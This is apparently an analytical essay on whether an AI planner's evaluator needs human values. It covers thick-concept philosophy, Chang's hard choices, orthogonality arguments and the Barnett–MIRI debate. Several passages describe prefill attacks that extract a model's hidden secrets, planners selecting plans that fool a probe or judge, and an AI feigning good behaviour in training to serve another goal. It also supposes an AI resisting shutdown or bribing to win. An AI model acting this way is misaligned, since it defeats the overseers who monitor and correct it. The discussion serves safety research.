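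The most effective techniques in every setting were prefill attacks, in which researchers write the beginning of the model's reply and the model reveals the secret as it completes the text. These attacks need no access to the model's internals. This suggests that a concealed fact can be easy to extract when the model can already express it in words. A video predictor may have no words for its variables, and a reporter that simulates people has no hidden answer that a different opening would elicit.

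None of these experiments used a recovered variable as a planner's objective. Mallen and colleagues compared the probes' scores with known answers, and Cywiński and colleagues checked whether the auditor guessed the secret. Planning would be a harder test, because a planner can select plans whose tampering the probe misses, just as it selects for a judge's errors.

Researchers could measure this in a simulated vault, where the program records the diamond's real location. They would compare the probe's accuracy on randomly chosen plans with its accuracy on the plans the planner selects.

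## Does judging outcomes against a human goal require sharing human values?

People who agree on every fact about a guest's visit can still disagree about whether the robot was considerate, so a planning wrapper might need an evaluator that shares our values. Judging a visit can involve three tasks, and whether the evaluator must share our values may depend on the task.

An evaluator may have to apply a concept as the people who use it do, so that it calls a visit considerate when the owner and her friends would. It may have to settle cases that their usage leaves open, such as whether a robot that reads a guest's messages to anticipate her needs is considerate or intrusive. It may also have to care about the result enough to be motivated to make visits more considerate.

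An evaluator can judge outcomes against a human goal without being motivated to pursue it. In a wrapper, the evaluator computes the score and the planner acts on it. A theatre company that wants a robot to play a neglectful host could keep the evaluator and reverse the sign of its scores. The robot would then avoid considerate behaviour, but it could do so reliably only if the evaluator still recognized that behaviour as well as before. Settling a new case does require values, but they need not be the evaluator's own, much as an executor interprets an unclear will by what the dead person cared about. Philosophers have long disputed whether applying a concept requires values.

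### The outsider

"Considerate" and "cruel" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate with little or no description. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985.

The dispute goes back to a 1981 paper by John McDowell against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and don't state facts. Some non-cognitivists split a concept like "cruel" into a neutral description, which determines what the concept applies to, and an attitude of disapproval toward whatever fits it. McDowell asked whether an outsider could learn such a description by watching a community that admires some virtue. With "cruel" in place of his unnamed virtue, this part of his argument runs:

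1. If a neutral description determined which acts are cruel, an outsider could learn to recognize new cases of cruelty without even trying to understand why people condemn it.
2. No outsider could do this.
3. So no neutral description determines which acts are cruel.

This outsider is more detached than someone who merely lacks the community's values. In passages quoted in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007), McDowell accepts that someone could predict how people use a term without sharing their admiration, but doubts that anyone could do so without trying to make sense of it.

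Williams concluded that applying a thick concept requires understanding its users' values but not sharing them. His premises are that an insightful observer can learn to anticipate how a community will use a concept without holding the community's values, and that she must grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination to do so. Blomberg objects that nobody has clearly explained how grasping that point in imagination differs from accepting it, if grasping it takes more than knowing a neutral description.

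We can test both arguments on the household robot's guest. Suppose an outsider to hospitality watches a hundred visits and notes which ones people call welcoming. In most of these, the host offers food and keeps the guest company. Then a host gives an exhausted guest a blanket and a book and leaves the room. An outsider who judges by outward resemblance will probably group this visit with those in which the host ignored the guest. One who has worked out that people want guests to feel at ease will probably judge it correctly, even if she thinks hospitality is a waste of time. This fits what Williams says, but it doesn't prove McDowell's second premise, because the outsider who relied on resemblance might also have succeeded after watching more visits with tired guests.

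R. M. Hare, one of the non-cognitivists McDowell had in mind, rejected that premise. He imagined a hard-bitten person who can recognize the qualities people call kind but doesn't esteem them. Hare thought this person could easily predict that others would also call someone with slightly different qualities kind. Blomberg answers that Hare assumes the old and new cases resemble each other in some neutral way, which is what McDowell doubts.

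Blomberg nevertheless finds McDowell's argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often, because it relies on a contestable intuition about what the outsider could learn. The answer may also vary between concepts. According to Blomberg, the philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks that the cases of "cruel" share a neutral description, as do the cases of "courageous", but that the cases of "funny" do not.

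### Taking a concept apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* distinguishes the question of how thick concepts combine evaluation with description from whether the meaning of thick words includes evaluation at all.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that nobody can tell what an interesting thick concept applies to without making some evaluations. But they say McDowell's argument refutes only analyses in which the description settles every case. A concept can consist of a description and a thin evaluation even if the description settles only some cases, so the argument doesn't show that thick concepts can't be separated into these two parts.

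They give two ways of doing it. In one, the description limits what a term can apply to, and evaluation determines which of those things it does apply to. Calling a distribution "just", for example, means saying that it is good because of some property it has as a distribution. Nobody can properly call a generous act "just" in this sense, since it isn't a distribution, but the description leaves open whether equal shares or shares according to merit are good.

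The other way, which Elstein and Hurka use for cruelty, puts a second evaluation inside the description. Hilary Putnam had objected that "causes deep suffering" doesn't define cruelty. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain and usually weren't cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to keep her from fulfilling her talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty means causing something bad out of a desire for it or indifference to it. This excludes the surgeons, and it includes the corrupter if failing to fulfil a talent is bad for a person.

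An engineer could build an evaluator with two separate parts. For "the host made the guest welcome", the descriptive part would identify treatment that affects the guest's ease and exclude irrelevant facts, such as whether the host filed his taxes on time. The other part would specify which treatment is good, such as constant company or freedom to read. This division shows where the owner's values are needed, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

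Other philosophers deny that such a division is possible. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that this commits them to holism, the view that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. She argues that it also commits them to particularism, the view that moral judgement does not rest on general principles. If they are right, a fixed list of weighted features is unlikely to capture "considerate", and an evaluator would have to judge each visit as a whole.

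Väyrynen argues in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that evaluation isn't part of the meaning of thick words such as "welcoming", or essential to the kind of thinking we do with them. His reasons are that general norms of conversation best explain the link between these words and evaluation, and that many of their other features also have explanations unrelated to evaluation. On this view, someone who calls a host welcoming describes how the host treats people, and listeners infer the praise because speakers normally approve of such treatment. An evaluator could then apply the word without representing the praise.

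A speaker cancels an evaluation when she calls someone considerate and adds, without contradicting herself, that she doesn't mean it as praise. *Separability and the Effect of Valence* reports experiments in which people could cancel the evaluation for positive thick terms but not for negative ones. Väyrynen's account may therefore fit "welcoming" better than "cruel", though the experiments concern how people reason about words, not what a machine needs in order to apply them.

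"The guest feels welcome" describes a state of mind, and it is debatable whether it expresses a thick concept, but the outsider's problem may arise anyway. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that if no neutral similarity unites the cases of an evaluative term, the same is probably true of many non-evaluative terms. He gives "pain" and "belief" as possible examples, since their cases may have nothing in common that we could state without psychological terms. A system might therefore need psychological concepts to learn what "pain" applies to, but it wouldn't follow that the system has to be in pain.

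### What successful prediction would show

If a system that doesn't value hospitality could predict almost perfectly which new visits people will call welcoming, that would show that applying the concept "welcoming" doesn't require caring about guests. McDowell and Williams could accept this, since neither requires the observer to share the community's values.

If the system were a language model, its success wouldn't refute McDowell's second premise. Such a model learns from text in which people thank hosts, complain about them and explain what a good host should do, so it could have learned to model the values behind the word "welcoming", which McDowell's outsider ignores. A fairer test would be to train a system on physical descriptions of visits, each labelled "welcoming" or "not welcoming", with all praise, blame and explanation removed. Success on visits quite unlike those in its training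 data would count against the premise, but failure might just be due to a lack of data.

Even success in the fairer test wouldn't show that anyone could write a neutral definition of "welcoming". Blomberg cites Jonathan Dancy's argument that neural networks make it at least possible to master a concept even if no neutral description captures what its cases have in common. This possibility helps a wrapper, because its evaluator needs correct scores but not a definition.

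Success also would not show that people apply the word correctly. Elstein and Hurka distinguish the cases to which a community means to apply a term from the cases to which the term actually applies. To predict what an egalitarian community will call just, a system has to know that its members think equal distributions are good, but whether a distribution is just depends on which distributions are in fact good. The prediction is enough for an owner who wants her friends to approve of the robot's hospitality, but not for one who wants her guests treated well even if her friends have poor taste in hospitality.

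### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Sometimes there is no established usage to predict. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that is built to maximize diamonds and then learns about neutrons. A carbon-14 atom forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier because it has two extra neutrons, so the agent has to decide whether a crystal made of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

Past usage may not answer this. The stones that people have called diamonds contain almost no carbon-14, so "atoms with six protons" and "atoms with six protons and fewer than eight neutrons" fit the old examples about equally well. Chemists define carbon by its number of protons because protons largely determine how atoms bond, and chemistry is mostly about bonding. Someone who wants her diamonds to last might prefer the narrower definition, since carbon-14 is radioactive and half of it turns into nitrogen in about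 5,700 years. Arbital notes that we can't guess which considerations the agent would use without knowing more about the agent.

The same difficulty is more serious for a goal such as "protect every person", which most people would write thinking of whole human minds. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but with smaller frontal cortexes. Arbital supposes that they can reason about means and ends and feel empathy but don't have recursive language, and that nobody disputes these facts. "Is a chimpanzee a person?" is then a question about how much we should care about chimpanzees. If an engineer redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, the new definition will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, so rebinding the goal this way "decides a value-laden question", as Arbital puts it.

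A trained evaluator will return a number for a chimpanzee even if nobody has considered how to score one. If all its training examples were adult humans and furniture, that number would depend on accidents of training. A language-model judge would do better because it has learned from long arguments about animals, but those arguments reach conflicting conclusions. It would have to resolve the conflict with some default, like the judges that used their own weights for style and correctness.

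The evaluator could instead forecast how people would decide after careful discussion. But then someone has to choose which people take part, what they read beforehand and how large a majority is enough, and each choice can change the answer. Facts about chimpanzees and the history of the word "person" don't determine the score, so the evaluator has to get these values from somewhere, even though it doesn't have to hold them itself.

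Most uses of a concept don't raise such questions. Arbital suggests that the routine part of rebinding, such as carrying "carbon" over to ordinary carbon-12 atoms, may be separable from the problem of identifying borderline cases and referring them to people. An evaluator built this way would need to detect borderline cases, which a confident classifier often fails to do.

### Trade-offs that nobody has made

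People can agree on how to classify every case and still not have a complete objective. Elstein and Hurka give the example of nepotism, which they take to mean favouring one's own children more than is appropriate. Suppose a parent gives her child's happiness 20 times the weight of a stranger's. Someone who thinks the appropriate weight is 10 times will call this nepotism, but someone who thinks it is 30 times won't. An evaluator that has to avoid nepotism needs a number for the appropriate weight, which few parents have.

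The planning rule requires numbers like this whenever a goal has more than one part, because it compares plans by a single score. Suppose the robot's owner wants her guest to have both company and rest. In this invented example, each plan gets points for both, and r is the value of a point of company relative to a point of rest, so that

> U = r × company + rest.

| Plan | Company | Rest | U if r = 0.5 | U if r = 1.5 |
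|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk with her | 8 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Talk with her and bring a cushion | 8 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Leave her with a book | 3 | 7 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Clean the room around her | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Talking beats the book only if r is above 0.8, and the owner may never have thought about r. An engineer could estimate it from her past choices, but company is probably worth more to a lonely guest than to a tired one, so a value fitted to last month's visits may be wrong tonight. De Font-Reaulx's method can infer some of a person's unexpressed values from others she holds, but it can't infer an exchange rate she hasn't formed.

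In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that sometimes no such rate exists. She thinks two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good, which AI designers usually assume is impossible. She calls such options "on a par", meaning roughly that they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, and she calls choices between them hard choices.

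Her main evidence is a test that makes one option slightly better. If the owner thought talking and leaving a book were equal, adding a cushion to the talking plan would make it the better one for her. But the owner may still judge that neither is better, so she can't have thought them equal before. No single score can represent the owner's judgements. If "neither is better" means equal scores, talking must score the same as leaving a book both with and without the cushion, yet it must score higher with the cushion than without.

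One could reply that the owner doesn't know which plan is better. Chang answers with the example of tasting two very different teas. A person can judge that neither tastes better to her now, and that slightly improving one wouldn't make it taste better than the other, even though she has all the information about her own taste. The example gives Chang's view some support but doesn't settle the question, since people can be unsure even about what they like.

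Another reply is that "better" is vague in such cases. Chang points out that we can settle a vague boundary by stipulating a more precise one, or even by flipping a coin between definitions. But a coin flip seems unsuitable for deciding which foster home is best for a child, which suggests that the difficulty there is not vagueness.

An engineer's remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the owner lacks information, the robot can look for more, and if her words are vague, she can make them more precise. If the plans are on a par, neither step will show that one is better. Under any of these explanations, an evaluator that sets r to 0.9 and ranks talking higher settles a choice the owner hasn't made.

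### Partial orderings and questions

An evaluator can use a range for r, such as 0.5 to 1.5, instead of a single value, and rank one plan above another only if the first scores higher throughout the range. U is linear in r, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. Chang's draft mentions a similar use of intervals for weights.

In the table, cleaning the room is worse than every other plan at both ends, and talking without the cushion is worse than talking with it. Neither of the two remaining plans is better than the other at both ends, so the evaluator leaves them unranked, as a partial ordering allows. This matches the owner's judgement that the cushion improves the talking plan without making it better than the book.

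The planner then needs another way to choose between the remaining plans. It can ask the owner, and even if it has considered thousands of plans, it only has to ask about the few left at the end. If she isn't available, it could choose the plan that is easiest to undo, though someone has to decide that this is a good rule. A very wide range leaves many plans unranked, so the planner has to ask constantly, while with a narrow one it makes decisions for her. Chang accepts that asking people is slow and will make such systems impractical in some areas, but she thinks areas full of hard choices may not suit AI anyway.

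What the evaluator should learn from an answer depends on what the owner meant by it. Chang distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it. In her example, a hiring committee has to choose between Arun, who is more productive, and Bing, the more creative team member. If the committee commits to productivity, the machine should raise the weight on productivity just enough to put Arun first, and use the new weight for later candidates. If the committee picks Arun without committing to productivity, the machine should record the choice and leave its weights unchanged. The robot's owner could likewise commit to company over rest, which would narrow the range to values of r that put talking first, or she could pick talking only for tonight.

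Chang argues that a forecast of the committee's commitment can't replace the commitment, however accurate the machine's forecasts usually are, because committing to an option gives it value it didn't have before. That claim is contested, but even those who reject it face a practical problem. Suppose the robot predicts that its owner would commit to company, and narrows the range without asking her. If she would have picked talking for that one evening only, the robot will put company first for later guests whose cases she would still find hard, again without asking her.

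## If the evaluator needs judgement, does the construction still work for any goal?

Armstrong's argument assumes an evaluator, because it pairs an oracle with a human-level AI that already has goal G. The AI only has to compare numbers if G is to make paperclips, but if G is to be considerate to guests, it has to decide which visits were considerate and how to weigh company against rest. Those decisions are most of what having the goal involves. The argument then looks circular, because it gets a superintelligent agent with goal G by assuming an agent with goal G.

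### What the construction can extend

The argument assumes such an agent, but its conclusion is stronger than that premise. Armstrong's opponents hold that very high intelligence rules out some goals. Most would presumably grant that an agent of ordinary intelligence can have a cruel or pointless goal, since some people do. The argument works against them because adding the oracle makes the agent far more competent without changing its goal. It doesn't work against someone who thinks even a human-level AI couldn't have G, and Armstrong argues separately that one could.

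The construction works only for goals that some evaluator can already check. This restriction matters more as the oracle improves, because a better oracle can describe outcomes much larger or stranger than any the evaluator has assessed.

A person may have too many forecasts to judge. At one minute each, 9,000 forecasts take 150 hours. A single forecast can also be too long to read in full. Suppose a plan affects a million hotel guests, and the evaluator reads about a random 1,000 of them. That is enough to estimate, to within a few percentage points, what share of all the guests are treated considerately. But if the plan gets 100 of the million locked in a cellar, there is a 90% chance that none of them is in the sample. The evaluator could ask the oracle whether anything terrible happens to anyone, but the oracle would then have to decide what counts as terrible, so part of the judgement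 would move from the evaluator to the oracle.

Strange outcomes are harder to judge. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that people could never have thought of and that don't fit our concepts well. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he imagines humans who serve ants and asks what instructions from the ants would have worked well.

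In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, then release and kill them beside the colonies. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have forbidden this and can't understand it. In another story, the humans may take only actions that the ants can recognize. When a fungus spreads, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In a third, the humans may only give the ants information. They can explain where food and predators are, but not what an infectious disease is.

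Armstrong's pair would do better than that last group of humans. An ant that asked the oracle "Which of these actions leaves the colony alive?" could choose the antifungal without knowing what it was, because an evaluator has to understand a plan's result but not its method. But any effect the ant has no concept for makes no difference to the score it gives the plan, however much that effect would have mattered to an ant that understood it.

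The analogy may exaggerate the problem, since people can learn new concepts from an explanation and ants can't. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers implicitly have a smaller gap in mind. But a smaller gap can also make a goal ambiguous. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article on orthogonality asks whether a paperclip maximizer might interpret "paperclip" more loosely once it learns that static electricity can hold papers together. Either interpretation works for Armstrong's purposes, because an agent with either goal would be a superintelligence with a bizarre aim. But the owner of a household robot needs it to follow the meaning of "considerate" that she had in mind.

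### Rating an outcome as a factual question

Yudkowsky offers a way to keep value judgement out of the evaluator. Following David Hume, he separates statements that rank things as better or worse from what he calls simple facts. We can find out whether it is sunny by looking out of the window, but to conclude that going outside is better than staying in, we also need a premise about what is better.

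"How many paperclips would result?" and "Which policy would result in many paperclips?" are both questions of fact. An agent that acts on the answers never has to consider whether paperclips are worth having. It could take a person apart for raw material without disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it never computes that value.

An engineer can try the same move with human goals by replacing "Was the visit considerate?" with "How would the owner rate this visit?" The new question is about a person's behaviour, and a system that cares nothing for guests could answer it. But it needs more detail before it has a definite answer. The objective becomes

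> U(y) = E[R(p, d(y), c)],

where p is the person who gives the rating, d(y) is the description of the outcome y that she receives, c stands for the conditions in which she thinks about it, and R is the rating she would give. In this invented example, the person and the visit stay the same:

| What the owner learns | Conditions | Her rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The guest spent an hour alone | She answers at once | 3 |
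| The guest had been travelling since dawn and spent an hour alone with a book | She answers at once | 8 |
| The same, and the guest wondered whether she had done something wrong | She talks to the guest the next day | 5 |

A good enough predictor could get all three ratings right, but the ratings don't determine which of them the planner should maximize. Somebody has to choose p, d and c, and that choice is a value judgement even if everything after it is prediction.

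Choosing whose judgement to use means choosing between the owner and the guest, and between the owner now and the owner later. If a year with the robot would make the owner less fond of company, a planner that uses her later ratings can raise its score by changing her. Relying on her judgement also assumes she would give roughly the same answer if asked twice.

Every description leaves something out. A camera picture of a diamond, for example, may not show that a thief has already replaced it. The engineer therefore needs a rule for what goes into d(y). If the planner can influence which sentences go in, it will favour true ones that make a visit look good.

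The conditions cover how long she thinks, what she learns first and whom she talks to. For a modest change, such as telling her about the guest's journey, there is very probably a fact about what she would say. Conitzer describes a case where there may not be one. Humans set up a council to work out what ants would want if they could understand physics, and on its advice they accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light. The council is divided, and Conitzer doubts that it is meaningful to ask what the ants would want. An ant that understood relativity would be so unlike the original ant that we might learn little from its wishes about the original's.

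### Christiano's doubts

A factual question is useful to a planner only if engineers can get the planner to act on the right answer. According to the orthogonality article, which adds "if we're quoting him correctly", Christiano has suggested that people may be able to supervise only direct functions of sense data. People can check an evaluator's score for a picture of a smiling guest, but not its score for her unspoken feelings.

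In his comments on the same page, Christiano is more concerned with the resources required. He suggests that optimizing sense data may be a core feature of some useful algorithms, and that redirecting them to anything else may take a constant fraction of a system's resources. He also suggests that complex goals may need extra work. If goals take up only a tiny share of a system's storage, they can't shape its behaviour in fine detail. To him, the literal form of orthogonality seems to require very large computations that are mostly independent of the goal.

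That is why he thinks the construction is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. A system could refer to a complex goal indirectly, as in "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there". "What the owner would rate highly" is a goal of this kind. He notes that even such a reference may take more space than the simplest goals.

A planning wrapper looks like the design he says orthogonality needs, because most of its computation is in a predictor that doesn't depend on the goal. In practice the separation is incomplete. For example, some web agents put the user's request in the predictor's prompt.

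Christiano presents these as possibilities and says that nobody really knows what is going on here. He also doesn't expect a small loss of efficiency to be disastrous. In his toy model, two projects race, and each one's productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being more productive than the other.

### Does intelligence include judging goals?

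If evaluating outcomes takes judgement, one might expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to apply that judgement to its own goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) build an argument on this in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They say the usual case for existential risk from AI rests on the orthogonality thesis and on the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

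The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" means different things in the premise about superintelligence and in the orthogonality thesis. In the premise, it means general intelligence, like the human kind but greater. People with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

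Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, much stronger version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. To be dangerous, it must be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Yet the argument for risk assumes that it can't think that winning by superior play is more honourable, or that some goals are better than others. They find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a system that can consider electricity and bribes would not also consider whether winning is worthwhile.

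The planning rule gives a reason to draw the line there. The program can forecast that people would call the bribe dishonourable, just as it can forecast a power cut, and both facts can appear in y. A power cut changes the score because it changes the chance of winning, but dishonour changes the score only if it leads someone to stop the game. Such a program can have any thought, but a thought affects its choice only through U. People sometimes revise their goals on ethical grounds, which shows that some general intelligences do this, but it doesn't follow that all must.

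Yudkowsky also argues that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy, it makes no practical difference whether someone refuses to call it intelligent because its goals are unreasonable. The case for risk can then use one notion throughout, the power to bring things about. He considers comparing an agent that has unreasonable goals to a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5, which would presumably do worse because of its error. He answers that the particles that make up the world contain no ranking of outcomes, so a designer can change what an agent prefers without making its predictions worse.

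Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument for risk. The first is to say that reflection on goals is impossible because any goal is as good as any other, but they say the argument's defenders have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The second is to say that a system could see that its goal was wrong but lack the motivation to change it. They think this needs its own defence, because philosophers such as Kant held that moral insight brings motivation. A planning wrapper seems to be an example of insight without motivation, since its judge can describe exactly why a plan is wrong while the planner uses only the judge's score.

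Their objection is stronger when the score comes from a language model than when it comes from a formula that counts paperclips, because the model may refuse to give one. A model that can work out what "considerate" requires in a new case can also recognize a harmful goal. The ability to interpret a subtle goal may therefore make an evaluator less goal-neutral. But this depends on training, and a model trained differently could interpret the goal just as well and score the outcomes without refusing.

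### Barnett's argument and the replies

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made one part of the alignment problem easier than Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Rob Bensinger and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once suggested.

Barnett distinguishes between specifying an explicit function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would and getting an AI to care about maximizing that function. He claims progress only on specifying the function. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. He expected later models that handle both images and text to be able to say whether an outcome was good nearly as reliably as people can.

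He accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he argues that an AI that merely understands them might lie or stay silent, whereas an explicit function gives people an answer they can use. One could, hypothetically, "hook up" such a function "to a generic function maximizer", as a planning wrapper does with its judge.

He cites two examples as evidence that MIRI once thought this function was hard to get. In a story by Yudkowsky, a person wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, but doesn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI.

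In the comments under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that such stories were never meant to show that an AI would have trouble predicting what people want. He said that because wishes are complicated, designers have to put something complicated into the AI's preferences, and that putting anything there reliably is the hard part. He compared better predictions of human judgement to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real component, but they don't bring the machine much closer.

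Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered an explicit value function an important part of the problem. Barnett replied by quoting Arbital's claim that a function from a complete physical description of the universe to our true values would probably solve "the whole problem". The quotation partly supports him, but a function that handles a complete physical description would do much more than a model that answers questions in English.

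Another reply is that training might correct an AI's predictions without correcting its preferences. False beliefs make its forecasts fail, but a wrong goal causes no similar failure. A critic answered that designers can make training punish wrong choices as well as wrong forecasts. The response was that an AI with an unrelated goal could behave well throughout training because it believed that doing so served that goal, and no training signal would distinguish it from an AI with the intended goal.

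A planning wrapper avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to train the judge to pursue a goal. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, regardless of the judge's own inclinations. This assumes that the judge reports its assessment honestly. The planner's search can also find plans that the judge scores too highly by mistake. One commenter describes harmful text that an evaluating model scores highly by accident. An agent that aims for high scores will use that text once it finds it.

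Barnett grants much of this. He writes that optimizing a human-level specification of our values to the extreme could produce "weird bugs", so people would still need scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. With that and other caveats, he gives better than even odds that using a model's judgements to train a roughly human-level AI would work to his satisfaction.

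### What each side would accept as evidence

Barnett thinks the relevant evidence is how well models judge outcomes compared with people. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection or value specification that humans can do and models won't be able to by 2028. He also offered to bet against anyone who doubted that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people.

Soares doesn't accept the comparison with ordinary people, because he denies that they can single out what is worth optimizing for, at least directly and in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimizer. He proposes training a model only on text up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. If the model came up with an indirect answer by itself, such as having the machines work out what humanity would want with more knowledge and reflection, that would count as some evidence.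 Soares says this would only tangentially test the ability he has in mind. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because there may not be enough text from before 1990 to train a strong model.

Bensinger wanted a concrete way that good language understanding would help humanity handle a superintelligence eight years away. Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the thread, said he would change his mind if developers could make models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) without adding filters on inputs or outputs.

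Kovarik's test is the most relevant to a planning wrapper, because a person attempting a jailbreak tries different wordings until one works, much as a planner tries different plans until the judge overrates one. A model could match people on every ordinary case, as Barnett expects, and still fail under that kind of search. David Krueger adds in the same discussion that an AI whose values differ slightly from ours might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit the difference. On that view, a model's good judgement of written outcomes is weak evidence that it would score a robot's forecasts well.

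The two sides still disagreed about evidence two years later. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized a new book by Yudkowsky and Soares for lacking empirical evidence. Observations of present models can't easily settle this disagreement, because Barnett's claim is about judges roughly as good as people, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with optimizers far more capable than the people who would check them.
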